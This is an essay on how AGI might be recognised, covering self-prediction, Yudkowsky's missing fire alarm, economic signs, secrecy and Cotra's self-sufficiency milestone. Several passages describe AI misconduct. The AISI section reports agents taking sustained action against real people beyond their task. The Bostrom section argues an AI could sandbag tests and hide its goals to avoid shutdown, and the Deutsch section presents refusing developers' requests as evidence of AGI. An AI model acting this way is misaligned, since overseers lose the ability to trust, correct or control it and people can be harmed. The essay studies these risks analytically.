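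A claim to be AGI covers unfamiliar tasks and long projects, where models' predictions of their own performance are least accurate. It also depends on facts outside the model, such as how well people do the same work and how much the model costs to run. Testers could still use a model's predictions to choose which jobs to try first, starting with those it predicts it will fail, which would be quicker than assigning jobs at random. But they would need to use its performance on those jobs, rather than its predictions, as the evidence.

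### Acting without being asked

The physicist David Deutsch provides the best argument for looking at independent action. *The AGI Paradox* reports his view that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not carrying them out. An AGI would therefore be entitled to refuse a behavioural test, just as a person might refuse a physical examination by a stranger. If a system turned down its developer's requests for reasons of its own, that would be evidence that it chooses its own motivations, which a test score can't provide, and the developer would almost certainly notice.

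Most forecasts concern a machine that doesn't need this ability. A system that did every task better and more cheaply than people, but only when asked, would still meet the definition of HLMI. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, but a system can work unsupervised for weeks on a goal that someone else chose. *The AGI Paradox* adds that companies have a commercial reason not to build a machine that might refuse to earn them money. If that is right, AGI in Deutsch's sense may never appear, even if AGI in the sense most forecasters use does.

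Independent action isn't sufficient either. In 1988 the Morris worm, a small program with no real intelligence, spread across much of the early internet without further instructions from its author. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. This happened in a small number of runs, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI responded as an organisation would to a security failure, by pausing its riskiest evaluations, restricting internet access and monitoring tests as they ran. The agents' behaviour was a good reason to worry about control, but it did not show that they could do most human work.

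### Why a capable system might stay quiet

In Ian McDonald's 2004 novel *River of Gods*, police in India hunt down AIs above a permitted level of intelligence. One of its best-known lines is that any AI smart enough to pass a Turing test "is smart enough to know to fail it". The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a fuller argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. While an AI is weak, its developers can retrain it or switch it off, so if it has goals they do not share, it serves those goals better by cooperating than by resisting. It also has reason to under-report its progress and deliberately fail some of the harder tests, to avoid causing alarm. Its developers would see only a well-behaved and somewhat limited machine until it became strong enough to stop cooperating, a change Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn".

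Bostrom's AI needs aims that discovery would threaten, an understanding of its own situation, and the ability to keep up the pretence. The evidence that current models meet these conditions is incomplete. According to AISI's findings from December 2025, summarised in the law firm CMS's article *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), some models could deliberately underperform when told to, but there was no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models now often recognise when they are being tested.

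Training makes it harder for a model to hide its ability. Developers reward success, so if a model failed on purpose during training, they would keep adjusting it until it did better. To stay hidden, it would have to do its best in training, do worse in tests, and then avoid revealing its ability while working for millions of customers. A system without hidden aims would have no reason to try this.

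An AGI could conceal its abilities, but concealment is a poor default explanation for a low test score. If every failure were treated as possible pretence, no test could show that AGI had not arrived. It is more useful to compare a model's test scores with its work elsewhere, and to investigate when that work is much better.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no AI achievement would be impressive enough to make everyone agree that AGI had arrived. He was mainly concerned about people who planned to wait until AGI was clearly close before working on AI safety, but his argument also applies to recognising AGI after it exists.

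Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time, and in five of the eight groups of three real students, nobody responded. If three students had each decided independently, at least one would have responded about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Yudkowsky says the usual explanation is that each student tried to look calm while watching the others, who were doing the same.

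A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. Everyone who hears the alarm knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thinks AGI has no equivalent, and that many people who say they are waiting for better evidence are really waiting for permission to react.

The record since then mostly supports him. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people had proposed as signs that AGI was imminent, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI has since done all of these, and few people concluded that AGI was about to arrive. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, another typical candidate, didn't convince many people either. In 2026 AI solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and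 the argument about AGI continued much as before.

Some individuals did change their minds. In September 2026 the physicist Mykola Maksymenko, co-founder of the quantum software company Haiqu, told his team that he thought AGI was here (Koetsier, 2026, *A Quantum Physicist Told His Team ‘I Think AGI Is Here.’*). The day after Astra's release, the programmer Reece (2026) wrote in *Reaching AGI* that within a year AI had gone from helping him code to writing better code than he could. He seemed to regard AGI as either present or close, and was mainly interested in what people should do with their lives afterwards. Even Greg Brockman, who believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, called it a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted by Siegler, and suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival.

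People had said similar things about earlier models. *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024) discusses a post by Vahid Kazemi of OpenAI, who thought in December 2024 that the company had achieved AGI and that its o1 model made this clearer. The economist Tyler Cowen said much the same of o3 in 2025, and the policy writer Dean Ball said it of Claude Opus 4.5 a few months later. Because a new candidate appears every few months, no single release gives everyone a reason to agree at once. Todd's simpler explanation, in *Do we already have AGI?*, is that ability and generality both increase continuously, so any dividing line is partly arbitrary. *agi considered harmful* compares the question to asking when machines overtook people at mechanical work, and concludes that "we may not even notice the day it is true".

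*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* treats the dispute over AGI as a sign that it is close. It compares this to a trip to New York, where travelers agree on the general direction from far away and start arguing about whether they meant Brooklyn or Broadway only when they get close. The argument has some merit, since nobody seriously argued about whether the chess computers of the 1990s were AGI. But the dispute has lasted at least two years, and companies that benefit from the label have helped to keep it going, so it is a poor guide to the date.

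Forecasts may give no warning either. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a person who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, a forecaster who gives AGI a constant 8% chance each year would still put her median about eight years away on the day before it arrived.

Another reader had a more practical objection to Yudkowsky. People respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so they might also learn to respond to a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone if they chose it in advance and agreed on what to do. OpenAI's "critical" rating for cybersecurity, which delayed Astra's release, is a little like this because the company set the threshold beforehand. Such an alarm would suit a specific danger better than AGI, since people would first have to agree on what it was meant to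 warn them about.

### Economic and physical signs

The argument that an AGI would have obvious effects is strongest when AGI is defined by work and cost. If a machine could do every job better and more cheaply than people, companies would have a strong incentive to buy it, and wages, prices and output would visibly change. A machine that met only a cognitive definition might cost too much to affect any of them.

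Economists could agree in advance that some combination of economic changes would be very unlikely without AGI, even if they had never seen an AGI. The Algorithmic Bridge's 2023 essay *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* therefore goes too far when it argues that there can be no unmistakable signs of AGI because we could identify them only if we already knew how to recognise it. The harder problem is that such changes would come late and could have other causes.

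A reader of the essay proposed that human-level AGI has arrived when unemployment in advanced economies exceeds 30%. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home. If unemployment started at 4% and AI could take only those jobs, nearly three-quarters of the people in them would have to become unemployed for the rate to reach 30%. Many would retrain or stop looking for work, and people who stop looking don't count as unemployed. An economic crisis unrelated to AI can also bring unemployment close to 30%. Greece's rate was above 27% in 2013.

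Unless AI's effect on economic growth were huge, it would take years to detect. Suppose a country's annual growth usually differs from its average by about two percentage points. The uncertainty in an average over n years is then about 2/√n points. If AI added one point a year, it would take about 16 years for the gain to be twice this uncertainty. A gain of two points would take four years, and a gain of four points would take one. Statisticians would then have to show that AI caused the gain.

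In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a self-sufficient AI population as a physical milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Such a population would consist of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and eventually invent replacements for materials that ran short. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

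Most people would agree that a population like this had general intelligence, whatever their definition. But before the population is clearly self-sufficient, Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research, robots are common, and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are essential. Nobody can run the full test, but a company could try a partial one by leaving a mine, a chip factory and a power station to machines for a year and counting how often people had to step in.

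The milestone would also come well after AGI under most cognitive definitions, because it requires robots and factories as well as ability. Cotra doubts that the AI industry would need more than a couple of years to put the necessary abilities to use. She is mainly interested in whether AI could take over the world, and she warns that it might do so while still depending on people for some physical work, so anyone who waited for self-sufficiency before acting on that risk could be too late.

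### Systems that outsiders cannot see

All of these signs are harder to read if the developer keeps its system private. In September 2023 an anonymous account posted that "AGI has been achieved internally", and a week later Sam Altman repeated the sentence on Reddit, then edited his comment to say he was joking. As The Algorithmic Bridge points out, outsiders had no way to check. The essay suggests that forecasters predict when an influential person with strong evidence will first claim AGI, instead of when AGI will exist. Even that prediction could be hard to settle. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Nvidia's Jensen Huang named a definition, test or threshold when they said AGI had arrived. But OpenAI had released Astra, so other people could test it.

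OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The Algorithmic Bridge predicts that the first AGI will affect the outside world no more than GPT-4 did during those seven months. That was a reasonable view in 2023, but companies now use their own models for research. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. At that pace, seven months of private use would produce about 14 months of progress at the old rate. Competitors might notice the faster progress without being able to tell whether it came from AGI, more chips or better staff.

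Secrecy has delayed recognition even of an invention that was easy to define. The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903, then kept their aeroplane largely out of sight while they looked for buyers. In January 1906, *Scientific American* still doubted their reports of long flights. Public demonstrations in France in August 1908 ended the doubt.
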